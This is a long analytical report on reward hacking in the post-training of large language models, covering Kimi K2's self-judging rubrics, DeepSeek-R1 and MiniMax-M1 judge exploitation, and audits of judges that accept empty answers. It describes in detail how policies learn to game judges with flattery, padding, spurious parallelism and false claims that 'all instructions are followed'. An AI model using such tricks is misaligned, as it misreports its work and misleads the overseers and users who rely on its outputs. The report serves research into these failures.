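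### A critic that changes during training

The developers can mark rubrics as mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors", which are presumably the preferences it picked up in earlier training. Some flexibility makes sense. If a user asks for a birthday message that opens with a compliment, a critic that applied the ban on opening praise mechanically would mark down the right answer. But if K2 favors flattery, the same flexibility lets it weigh that preference against the rule prohibiting flattery.

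While the actor trains, the developers also keep updating the critic, using the actor's current answers to prompts with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics problems. They don't specify how the update works, but a natural version would show the critic one correct and one incorrect solution and reward it for picking the correct one. Bai and colleagues expect the updates to ground the critic's more subjective judgments and keep its standards in step with the actor as it changes.

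It is unclear whether the actor and the critic share one set of parameters during this process or are separate copies of K2. If they share parameters, every update that makes the actor more likely to use a phrase could also make the critic score that phrase higher, whereas a separate critic would change only through its own training.

### The rubrics and the exploits they target

The report's appendix on rubrics prints three core rubrics and two prescriptive ones.

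| Rubric | Type | What the critic looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | Core | A succinct answer that fully meets the request, without needless detail or long lists; one definite answer where the user expects a choice |
| Conversational fluency and engagement | Core | Coherent, natural dialogue with useful observations, sparing follow-up questions and a fitting tone |
| Objective and grounded interaction | Core | Attention to the request itself, without comments on the query or the conversation and without flattery |
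| Initial praise | Prescriptive | No compliment to the user or the question at the start |
| Explicit justification | Prescriptive | No sentence or clause explaining why the answer is good or how it met the request |

The rule against initial praise blocks the exploit in the four-answer example at the start of this report, where the judge gave two extra points for a compliment. Opening with praise is easy for a policy to learn because praise fits in front of any answer to any prompt. It's also easy to recognise, so a critic should rarely misapply the rule.

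The rule on explicit justification applies to text written more for the judge than for the user. When a generative judge has to decide whether an answer covers all three parts of a question, it could accept a closing line such as "This response covers all three parts in depth" as evidence, even if the line is false. The rule still allows an answer to describe its own contents, for example with the heading "Costs and risks", but not to comment on how thoroughly it has dealt with them.

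Like Qwen3-VL's penalties for known faults, both rules cover only patterns that the developers had thought of, and a policy can learn similar ones that the rules miss. For example, a compliment in the last line doesn't break the rule on initial praise. The third core rubric covers flattery anywhere in the answer, but the critic weighs it along with everything else. None of the five rubrics mentions agreement with a user who is wrong, which can raise a judge's score even without praise.

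None of the five rubrics measures whether the answer is true, either, though Bai and colleagues list factuality as one of the qualities the self-critique reward should improve, along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and safety. The critic's standard for truth must therefore come from the hand-written rubrics, its verifiable training or its priors. The same is true of its standard for good prose. The core rubrics favor answers that are brief, fluent and neutral in tone, which is a reasonable description of a good assistant but covers little of what makes a short story worth reading.

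### The admitted preference for confidence

The developers warn that their rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. They attribute this to the core rubrics, which reward a single, direct answer when the user wants a recommendation or an explanation, and to the prescriptive rules, which they say prohibit self-assessments, disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. The developers suggest that later versions could handle uncertainty with more nuance.

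The second cause doesn't match the printed rules, which ban initial praise and explicit justification but not hedging. The critic might have stretched the ban on justification to cover every remark an answer makes about itself, so that it treated "this may not be accurate" the same way as "this is accurate". Or the developers may have used further prescriptive rules that they didn't print. This seems likelier, because they describe the ban on hedging as part of the rules rather than as the critic's misreading. If so, nobody outside Moonshot can say which other habits the critic punished.

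A more capable critic wouldn't fix this problem, because if its instructions penalise hedging, it will penalise hedging more reliably. Most exploitation depends instead on a critic misapplying its instructions or overlooking something, and a more capable critic makes fewer of those mistakes.

The cost to users is easy to underestimate, because an overconfident answer can name the likeliest option every time. Take a hundred questions on which the policy's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. A candid policy gives its guess and says that it is 60% sure. The policy that the rubrics favour gives the same guess as a fact. Both are wrong forty times, so a test that counts correct answers can't tell them apart. The Brier score can. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better:

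candid: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

overconfident: 0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0 − 1)² = 0.40

Users of the second policy also lose a way to tell which answers to check. The developers don't report how often K2 overstates its certainty, so their warning is only a prediction based on the rubrics.

### Safeguards outside the rubrics

K2's developers also built several checks into other parts of training, including one for complex instructions, such as a request for a text with a given length, structure and style. A program verifies what it can, and a model judge assesses the rest. The developers then add a "hack-check layer" that looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. This complements the rule on explicit justification, which discourages the policy from praising its own compliance at all. The developers describe the layer only for instruction following,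 so it may play no part when the critic ranks a poem or a piece of advice.

A second check is a separate faithfulness judge, which goes through an answer sentence by sentence and flags factual claims that the material in the conversation doesn't support. Its verdicts serve as a reward. Checking each sentence should make a single invented claim easier to catch in a fluent and otherwise sound answer. Because the judge needs material to check against, the method suits a summary of a document or a report on search results much better than advice from general knowledge.

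The evidence on faithfulness is fairly good, at least for the finished model. All three benchmarks compared below give higher scores to answers that stick to their sources.

| Benchmark | Grader | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Three proprietary models | 88.5 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| HHEM | A small open model | 98.9 | 88.9 | 94.5 |
| FaithJudge | o3-mini | 92.6 | 83.4 | 75.7 |

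A real improvement is the more likely explanation for K2's FACTS Grounding result, because K2 also leads both open rivals on two tests with other graders. The FACTS Grounding result alone would be weaker evidence, since the developers modelled their faithfulness judge on that benchmark's method and K2 could have learned to satisfy that style of grading. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the faithfulness judge, because the three models differ in nearly everything else too.

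Token budgets limit a different exploit, which is lengthening answers to earn more reward. The developers set a maximum length for each type of task, cut off any answer that exceeds it and assign a penalty. Their stated aim is to reduce computing costs, but the budget also caps what a policy can gain from a critic that favors long answers. Such a critic still gives the policy an incentive to pad answers below the cap. If 300 tokens would serve the user and the budget is 1,000, the policy can more than triple the length of its answer. The core rubric on clarity, which favors succinct answers, has to discourage this padding.

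The last safeguard is an auxiliary loss, the PTX loss, which trains K2 to imitate examples the developers selected by hand alongside each reinforcement-learning update. The developers use it to keep K2 from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the reinforcement-learning tasks. It may also limit reward exploitation because, unlike a drift penalty, it pulls the policy towards answers that people chose for their quality. If some of those answers hedge appropriately, the loss would directly counter the rubrics' preference for confidence, but the developers don't describe the examples in enough detail to tell whether any do.

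Bai and colleagues describe all these measures, and the rubrics, without an ablation, meaning a comparison with a model trained without the measure. The effect of K2's safeguards against exploitation is therefore unknown, even for those that look sensible. The paper says that token budgets significantly improve efficiency and that the auxiliary loss substantially improves generalisation, but gives no figures for either claim. Bai and colleagues did run an ablation for QK-Clip, a technique that keeps pretraining stable, by training two small models, one with it and one without, and plotting the loss of both. A comparable test of the rubrics would take more work, because people or an independent judge would have to assess the answers.

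### The case for self-judging

The design's strength is that K2's critic trains on the actor's current answers. A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change, as Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did. If the actor drifts into a new style during training, that style also appears in its answers to verifiable problems, where the critic can learn that the style doesn't make a solution correct.

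Self-judging also keeps the judge from falling far behind the policy, which happened to Qwen3's reference-based judge in contest mathematics. A model may even judge better than it writes, since it is often easier to spot a contradiction in an argument than to write an argument without one.

Training a critic on verifiable problems could plausibly reduce some of its biases on other tasks too. For example, a critic that favours answers with many headings will misjudge mathematics solutions whenever the incorrect one has more headings, and a program can catch the error by checking the solutions. If the critic applies the same preference when it compares essays, training it out in mathematics should also improve its judgement of essays.

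Some evidence suggests that training carries over between domains in this family of models. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi team's report on K2's successor, compares results before and after reinforcement learning on visual tasks with checkable outcomes, such as counting objects and reading charts. Scores on text-only tests also rose, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Because these tests have fixed answers, the result supports only transfer from one checkable task to another. The argument for K2's critic requires a broader kind of transfer, from checkable tasks to taste and candour.

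### Shared blind spots and unreliable transfer

The main objection is that an actor and a critic with the same origin tend to favor the same false claims. Suppose 70% of K2's answers to some question contain a false claim, and the critic prefers the answer with that claim in 70% of the comparisons where only one answer makes it. Over many comparisons, answers with the claim win 56% of the time and answers without it win 36%. Each update then makes the claim more common, whereas an independent judge that recognized it as false would make it less common.

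The same arithmetic makes self-judging helpful when K2 is usually right. If 70% of its answers are right and the critic also favours the right answer 70% of the time, training makes the right answer more common. This kind of self-judging therefore reinforces whichever answer the model already tends to give. That will often improve a capable model, and the average result can look very good. But training makes the model worse on questions it usually gets wrong, and neither the actor's answers nor the critic's judgments reveal the problem.

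Researchers have also measured self-preference, a bias towards a model's own text over that of other writers, in several judges. This is less of a concern for K2, because its critic ranks only K2's answers, so a general bias towards its own writing gives none of them an advantage. The critic could still favour the most typical answers over unusual ones. This may do little harm on factual questions, but in creative writing it would push the policy towards its own clichés. The developers sample answers with more randomness early in training, partly to encourage variety in creative writing, but the critic's rankings still determine which answers are reinforced.

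Training on verifiable problems may also lead the critic to prefer confident answers. An exact-match check does not measure tone, so it does not reward candour. In mathematics, a model's hedged solutions are also probably wrong more often. If 80% of unhedged solutions are correct but only 40% of hedged ones, a critic choosing between one of each, knowing that exactly one is correct, will be right 86% of the time by picking the unhedged one. This shortcut is sensible in mathematics, but applied to questions about medical symptoms or a business plan, it would reinforce the preference for confidence that the developers warn about.

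Only experiments can show whether the helpful or the harmful kind of transfer is stronger. The developers conclude that their framework brings comprehensive improvements, including in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but without an ablation that conclusion rests on the finished model's results. On Arena-Hard 2.0, K2's win rate in creative writing was 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six other models in the comparison. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 scored 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%.

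K2 thus had its largest lead in the category furthest from checkable answers. Someone who believes in transfer can read this as a success for the self-critique reward. But the model grading the test may share the training judge's preferences, which is also a concern with Qwen3's Arena-Hard score, and both explanations could be partly right.

Human votes are more informative here. By 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a public site where people choose between anonymous answers, based on more than 3,000 votes. This makes it hard to argue that self-judging had badly damaged K2's answers. The votes don't show whether the critic rewards unwarranted confidence, because people who don't know the answer to their question may also prefer the reply that sounds surer. A direct test would give the critic pairs of answers, one that admits a real uncertainty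 and one that hides it, at several points in training, to see whether it wrongly comes to prefer the answer that hides it.

The case for self-judging is strongest for qualities that checkable tasks also require, such as consistency and attention to instructions. It is much weaker for candour, because K2's rubrics and the shortcut from mathematics both work against candid answers.

### Kimi K2.5 and the reward for parallel work

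Moonshot released K2.5, which also takes images and video, in early 2026. Its developers organise reinforcement learning by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning, coding or tool use, and mix text and images within each. They want improvements learned from images to carry over to text and the reverse. A generative reward model covers both kinds of input, so its errors could carry over too. For instance, if the reward model overrates a tidy layout in written reports, the policy may also earn extra reward for a tidy layout when it builds a web page from a screenshot.

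*Kimi K2.5* gives a more exact account of one particular reward, which trains the model to divide a task among copies that work in parallel. An orchestrator splits up the task and hands the parts to subagents, whose parameters stay frozen. Only the orchestrator learns, from the reward

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures the success and quality of the final solution. The developers added r_parallel, a reward for creating subagents, because the orchestrator could otherwise settle into doing everything itself. But that term invites an exploit of its own, which they call spurious parallelism: the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The term r_finish, a reward for subtasks that the subagents complete, is there to prevent this.

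It can't close the gap alone, since an orchestrator could hand out ten trivial subtasks and collect both bonuses when all ten finish. Two further measures make that less attractive. The developers lower λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that in the end only the quality of the solution counts. They also limit the orchestrator's work by its critical steps, where each stage costs

steps of the orchestrator + steps of the slowest subagent

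If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 4, 6 and 10, the stage counts as 11 steps, one for the orchestrator and ten for the slowest subagent. Padding the stage with ten more one-step subagents leaves the count at 11. Splitting the ten-step job into two five-step jobs lowers it to 7, because the slowest subagent now takes six steps. The orchestrator can reduce the count only by shortening the longest branch.

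Padding isn't penalised either, so an orchestrator that learned to pad early, while the bonuses still applied, would have little incentive to stop. The results suggest that the division of labour was mostly genuine. On broad search tasks, the F1 score, which combines completeness and accuracy, was 79.0% for the swarm of agents and 72.8% for a single agent, and the swarm cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. Neither figure includes the bonuses for creating subagents and finishing subtasks. The developers don't describe a run without r_finish in their account of the reward, so it isn't clear how common spurious parallelism would have been without it.

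Moonshot can fade out the r_parallel bonus because r_perf still measures what the bonus was meant to improve. K2's rubrics score open-ended answers, for which there is no such second measure. If the developers withdrew the rubrics towards the end of training, the critic would have to judge these answers using only its priors and its training on verifiable tasks.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot released the weights of K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains and at several levels of reasoning effort. Neither the abstract nor the company's launch announcement says what scores the general-domain answers, so neither shows whether K3 still ranks its own answers or whether Moonshot revised the rubrics that favoured confidence.

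The announcement does show how much judgment even a functional check can require. In one evaluation, models had up to 24 hours to speed up programs that run on graphics processors. Kimi (2026) notes that most of the models sometimes took small shortcuts in numerical precision, which the company accepted because the results stayed within its tolerance. A tolerance is meant to allow for rounding errors, but a model that optimises for speed can also use it to make programs faster by reducing their precision. Whether that counts as good engineering or as an exploit depends on how much imprecision the developers chose to allow.

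Kimi lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations, meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when the user's intent is ambiguous. This resembles the side effect that K2's developers predicted, since both models may act or answer decisively when a question or a caveat would serve the user better. But Kimi gives a different cause, K3's training on long and difficult tasks, and advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions.

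## Exploitation that developers report having seen

Moonshot's rules against opening praise and self-justification suggest that its developers had seen a policy earn reward with both habits, but Moonshot does not describe a training run in which this happened. Other developers do describe such runs, usually in a few paragraphs of a long document. These accounts are the most direct evidence that policies exploit judges in ordinary training, and not only in experiments designed to provoke exploitation.

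### DeepSeek-R1's reward rose while its programming got worse

DeepSeek-R1 went through two stages of reinforcement learning. In the second, rules scored mathematics, code and logic, while two reward models scored general prompts, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The policy exploited the helpfulness model, a scalar reward model built on R1's architecture. That model received only the final summary of each answer, not the reasoning before it.

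DeepSeek-V3 provided the preferences used to train this judge. The developers had it judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only the pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, so that length alone would not reliably predict the label.

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the policy exploited its reward model. It plots the reward during training next to the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. The reward goes up while the Codeforces results go down. The developers explain that if a reward model has systematic biases, a policy may learn answers that the reward model scores highly but people wouldn't prefer. They don't name the bias or show any of the answers.

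The preference data could still contain several biases. Averaging four verdicts, like voting, doesn't remove DeepSeek-V3's consistent preferences. The gap filter also discards close pairs, which are common among the answers that GRPO later gives the judge. Length could also bias the judge within a topic. If the longer answer usually won on requests for advice and the shorter one on factual questions, preferred and rejected answers could have the same average length across the dataset, and the judge could still learn to overrate long advice.

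DeepSeek kept the judge but used it for less time. The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers added general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400, because they had found that more steps with this kind of reward could lead to reward hacking. If the batch size stayed the same as in the first stage, those 400 steps covered 12,800 questions and about 205,000 answers. Rules still scored some of those answers. The developers did not use neural reward models for mathematics and code, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training and because retraining a reward model takes substantial computing resources.

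Stopping early makes sense if exploitation builds up over time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found in a controlled experiment that exploitation of a weak judge grew during training. But early stopping also gives up any gains from further training, and it doesn't remove exploits the policy has already learned. DeepSeek's developers don't explain why they chose 400 steps.

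The Codeforces curve is odd evidence of reward-model exploitation. It shows that the policy became worse at programming, not that its general answers became worse, and the helpfulness judge learned only from prompts that don't call for reasoning. The Qwen team also saw Qwen3-32B's programming score fall during its general-domain stage, and attributed this to training on a broader range of tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B model only on creative and empathetic tasks, and its scores fell by about six points each on IFEval and Collie, which test compliance with explicit constraints. They call this a "seesaw effect" and think conflicting objectives are the likely cause.

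A benchmark score can fall because the model is exploiting the judge or because of ordinary interference between tasks, and the fall alone doesn't show which. DeepSeek's developers could read the answers, so their diagnosis may rest on more than the graph, but outsiders have only the graph and the developers' account.

The finished model did much better than DeepSeek-V3 on open-ended benchmarks, scoring 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 92.3 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard result is not fully independent of training, because the developers used Arena-Hard's prompt format when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the preferences that trained the helpfulness judge. A policy that learned to satisfy this format would have an advantage on the benchmark, even though a different model grades it.

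### MiniMax-M1's judge preferred long answers

MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported a more specific problem with its judge, a generative reward model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its report on an open reasoning model, describes using the judge to score a general-domain set of 25,000 samples. Where a question has a known answer, the judge rates how well the policy's response matches it on a five-grade scale. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, it compares the response with a reference answer and returns −1, 0 or 1 for worse, similar or better.

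The developers found that the judge preferred longer outputs to shorter ones that might have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Even with a three-level score, this preference can determine a whole update. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, all about as good as the reference. A fair judge gives each of them 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the judge instead gives 1 to the two longest, the average is 0.25. Those two then have an advantage of +0.75 and the other six −0.25 (before any scaling), so the update rewards only length.

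The fixed reference does limit how long the answers grow. Once all eight answers are long enough to win, they all score 1 and the pressure to lengthen them disappears. The length at which this happens depends on the references, which MiniMax collected from its own and other companies' models. After training the judge, MiniMax chose among them with a tournament-style scoring round. If the judge scored the tournament, as seems likely, a preference for length would have favoured long references, and the policy would have had to write still longer answers to beat them.

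MiniMax tried to fix the judge before using it. The developers trained it on answers of many lengths, sources and levels of quality, added adversarial examples to expose its weaknesses, and changed its architecture. They also built a benchmark of blind human preference judgments to tune it against. They report that such offline measures "frequently failed to prevent length bias during RL training". This is the most useful observation in their account because they had tested the judge with some care. It also fits the earlier argument about the limits of RewardBench's fixed pairs.

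They then moved the check into training, tracking whether the policy was lengthening its answers without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, and recalibrated the judge as soon as they saw this. They also shaped, clipped and normalised the reward to make it less sensitive to extreme values. The report gives no figures for any of this, including the threshold that triggered a recalibration and the number of recalibrations. It also doesn't explain whether recalibrating meant retraining the judge on new answers or applying a correction for length.

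A simple cap on length, like Kimi K2's token budgets, would have suited M1 badly because MiniMax wanted long reasoning and raised the output limit from 40,000 tokens to 80,000 in stages. Longer answers could reflect either useful reasoning or reward-model exploitation, and telling which requires an independent measure of whether the extra length helped. Science questions with known answers provide that measure. Short stories have no such answers, and the developers don't explain what counted as task success for them. Their monitoring is therefore most believable on tasks where the judge was already easiest to check.

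DeepSeek and MiniMax both treated length as a separate fault to correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Reward models tend to rely on several correlated superficial features, so when developers suppress one, training can push the policy towards the others. For length, the most likely substitutes are flattery and expressed confidence. The paper also cites a test of length balancing in preference data, which is roughly what DeepSeek did. Balancing weakened the link between reward and length, but it lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Neither company has published evidence of whether its policy became more flattering or more confident after the correction.

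### Answers that vouch for themselves

Huang and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University found exploits that anyone can recognise by reading the model's output. They trained an open model, Rubicon-preview, from Qwen3-30B-A3B using a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training samples. In early runs that covered only a few capabilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and the reward spiked so sharply that further training was pointless.

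The researchers collected the answers with anomalously high rewards and sorted them into recurring patterns. Their published rubric targets two of these patterns: praise for the user's question at the start of the answer, and praise for the answer itself, such as a closing note that the response "has been organized according to the latest guidelines". They applied the rubric in all later stages.

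Kimi K2's prescriptive rules prohibit almost the same two habits. Huang and colleagues cite the earlier Kimi K1.5 report but not the K2 report, which came out a month before theirs, so the two teams may well have found the problem independently. If so, these exploits probably aren't specific to a single judge.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a similar exploit in training Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model, to follow complicated instructions. A second copy of Maverick served as the judge. Each prompt had a list of criteria, and the policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge passed its answer on all of them and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge accepted these claims.

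A lie of this kind earns more under the all-or-nothing reward. If an answer meets seven of eight criteria and a false claim persuades the judge that it meets the eighth, the reward rises from 0 to 1. A reward equal to the share of criteria met would rise only from 0.875 to 1. The researchers still had good reason to keep the stricter reward, because in their comparison it gave a final score of 58.1 on their benchmark, against 53.6 for the fractional version and 51.4 for the model before training.

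They made two changes to stop the false claims. They fine-tuned the judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 measure (1 is perfect). They also added two criteria to every prompt: the answer must be free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and its last sentence must be complete. The all-or-nothing reward helps here, because an answer that fails either criterion gets nothing.

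The researchers write that the added criteria "fully address this issue" in their experiments. Their evidence is qualitative. When they removed the criteria, the policy again produced artefacts and overlong answers. To illustrate the fine-tuned judge's effect, they print two answers to a request for a dragon-themed birthday invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained under the unmodified judge writes the invitation, adds a count of five exclamation marks, and then starts rewriting the invitation, more than once. The policy trained under the fine-tuned judge writes one invitation and stops, without commenting on it.

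The second invitation is much better and no longer falsely claims to follow the instruction, but it still breaks it, with ten exclamation marks. This is only one example, and the researchers don't report the judge's score for it, but they chose it to show the repair working.

Their benchmark results also leave some doubt. The trained model gained 6.7 points on their own benchmark and 2.9 on MultiChallenge, both graded by OpenAI's o3-mini. It gained only 0.1 on IFEval, which a program grades. The researchers regard IFEval as saturated, and a starting score of 89.9 does leave limited room for improvement. But o3-mini agreed with human experts about as often as the fine-tuned training judge did (0.723), so its grades are a second opinion that is no more reliable than the training judge's.

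The three sets of rules against self-praise and flattery differ more than their shared purpose suggests.

| Feature of the answer | Kimi K2's prescriptive rules | Rubicon-preview's filter | Criteria added for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" as the first sentence | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| The same compliment as the last sentence | Not covered | Not covered | Not mentioned |
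| "This is a thorough, well-structured answer" | Covered | Covered | Covered if the judge counts it as an artefact |
| "All five instructions are followed" | Covered | Unclear, since the filter looks for praise | Covered if the judge counts it as an artefact |
| Padding without any self-assessment | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the answer is cut off |

Kimi K2's core rubrics separately discourage flattery and needless length.

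The exploits differ partly because the judges assessed different things. Maverick's judge checked whether the answer met each requirement on a list, so the most direct way to mislead it was to claim that the answer met them all. A compliment would have done little to raise the score. One of Rubicon-preview's rubrics scores how well the answer makes a "genuine and empathetic connection" with the user, and there a compliment could plausibly pass for warmth. A developer who changes the rubric may therefore see new exploits that an old list of banned phrases won't cover.

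The penalties also differ. Kimi K2's critic is allowed to weigh most rules against its own preferences, while Rubicon-preview's filter sets the reward to zero when it detects an exploit, whatever the answer's other merits. A false alarm therefore removes all the reward from a good answer. For example, if a user preparing to interview a candidate asks whether a question is a good one, an honest "Yes, that's a good question" would receive zero reward. Huang and colleagues call the filter deterministic, but the version they print is a set of instructions for a language model, which can make mistakes.

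The developers credit the defence with more stable training and longer productive runs, but they publish no reward curves comparing runs with and without it. They look for exploits by inspecting the highest rewards, which reveals exploits that make a few answers stand out but can miss those that affect nearly every answer. For example, if the judge gives a small bonus to a confident tone and nearly every answer already has one, the average reward rises but no single answer looks anomalous.

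### What the number of reports can't reveal

These four cases show that exploitation occurs in the training of large open models. It occurred under a scalar reward model at DeepSeek, a generative one at MiniMax, and rubric-based judges in the other two projects. The accounts don't establish how common it is, because none gives the share of answers affected or the number of runs that did and didn't go wrong.

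Outside experiments suggest that the rate of self-certification depends heavily on the reward. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses IFEval's 541 prompts to compare policies trained with several rubric-based rewards. Under one existing reward, the policy ended 133 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those endings claimed compliance. Under another, the policy ended 17 answers this way, with one claim of compliance. The untrained model did so 10 times, also with one claim. Someone who had looked only at the second policy could reasonably have concluded that self-certification was not a problem.

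When developers report no exploitation, it is hard to tell whether any occurred. The Qwen team doesn't report any exploitation of Qwen3's scalar reward model, which is the same general kind of reward model as the one that failed in DeepSeek-R1. There may have been none, or the team may have stopped training before it became visible, fixed it without reporting it, or lacked a measurement that would have revealed it. Developers have little to gain from publishing failed runs, and DeepSeek and MiniMax look worse than their competitors here partly because they were more open.

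The reported forms of exploitation are probably a biased sample, because each came with an obvious sign: a falling benchmark score, a reward spike, or answers that grew longer or ended in strange text. Unwarranted confidence, which Kimi K2's developers expect their rubrics to encourage, may not produce any of these signs.

Whether results like Rubicon-preview's count as exploitation depends heavily on the developer's judgment. On average the model beat its base model by 5.2 points on seven mostly open-ended benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues conclude that its general abilities survived. Its score on one mathematics contest rose by about four points, but it lost 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of science questions. An outside comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found gains on several open-ended benchmarks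 and losses on two instruction-following tests, IFEval and IFBench. DeepSeek's developers treated a rising reward and a falling programming score as a symptom of reward hacking. Huang and colleagues describe their model, which had better writing scores and a lower programming score, as a success, and either team could be right about its own model.

To show how rubrics can control style, Huang and colleagues print a rubric for plain narrative, which asks for short, simple sentences and restrained emotion. They then ask the model when in its life it has felt most alive. The base model replies that it doesn't have such moments and offers to help the user think about the question. Rubicon-preview describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with lines such as "My body was a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present this as an example of more human-like writing and don't give its score.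 A judge following the rubric should not have rated this prose highly, but it could still have rewarded the invented trek, because the rubric has no criterion for whether the story is true.

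## Tests of judges without training a model against them

Outsiders can't rerun the training of Qwen3 or Kimi K2, but they can give a judge answers of known quality and count its mistakes. For Qwen3, they can test the same model that scored the policy's answers against references, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, because anyone can download it. These tests can measure false positives, the errors that a policy exploits. The Qwen3 report doesn't give a false-positive rate.

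### Answers without content

A failed training run prompted the audit in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were training Qwen2.5-7B on questions with reference answers, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and eventually nearly all consisted of one phrase introducing reasoning that never followed. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

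The researchers then gave a range of judges ten answers without content: a blank space, single punctuation marks, and words or phrases in four languages that introduce a solution without giving one. The questions came from three mathematics datasets and two general ones. Each judge saw a question, its reference answer and one of the ten answers, and had to decide whether the two answers matched, so every acceptance was an error. The table compares the error rates with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers with human labels.

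| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average (%) | Empty answers accepted, worst case (%) | Accuracy on ordinary answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.5 |

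Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged ordinary answers as accurately as GPT-4o but accepted empty ones more than four times as often, despite instructions to reject any unclear or incomplete solution.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with people's. The error rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the question itself and then compares the reference with its own solution, overlooking the policy's answer. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. They also tried a common safeguard, which has the judge write out its reasoning five times and takes the majority verdict. These are the average error rates for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct,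 in percent.

| Dataset | Standard prompt | Written reasoning and five votes | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR (general) | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| NaturalReasoning (general) | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 |

Removing the question almost eliminated the errors in mathematics, which supports the suspected cause. It helped much less on NaturalReasoning. Outside mathematics, a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Written reasoning and voting helped on the general datasets but made the judge slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they raised the average error rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. DeepSeek's developers rely on both techniques. The test didn't include their judges,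 but the results are a reason not to assume that either technique makes a judge robust.

Retraining worked far better. The researchers added 20,000 answers to a set of 160,000 graded ones. Each added answer was only the first sentence of a model's solution and was labelled as wrong. None of the ten test answers was among the added answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on the combined set accepted almost no empty answers and agreed with people as often as GPT-4o did.

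The added examples explain only part of the improvement. A judge fine-tuned on the original 160,000 answers alone had an average error rate of 1.1%, so ordinary fine-tuning on grading seems to remove most of the weakness. The added examples mainly improved the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had labeled the original 160,000 answers. Surprisingly, the smaller judge learned to grade from those labels without picking up the larger model's weakness for empty answers, presumably because few answers in the data triggered it.

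### What this implies for Qwen3's reference-based reward

The Qwen team chose a model judge over strict rules partly to avoid rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. The audit shows that the same model can accept incorrect answers on a large scale, even when it is given the reference answer. The audit doesn't show how often this happened in Qwen3's training, because error rates depend heavily on the judge's prompt, which the team hasn't published.

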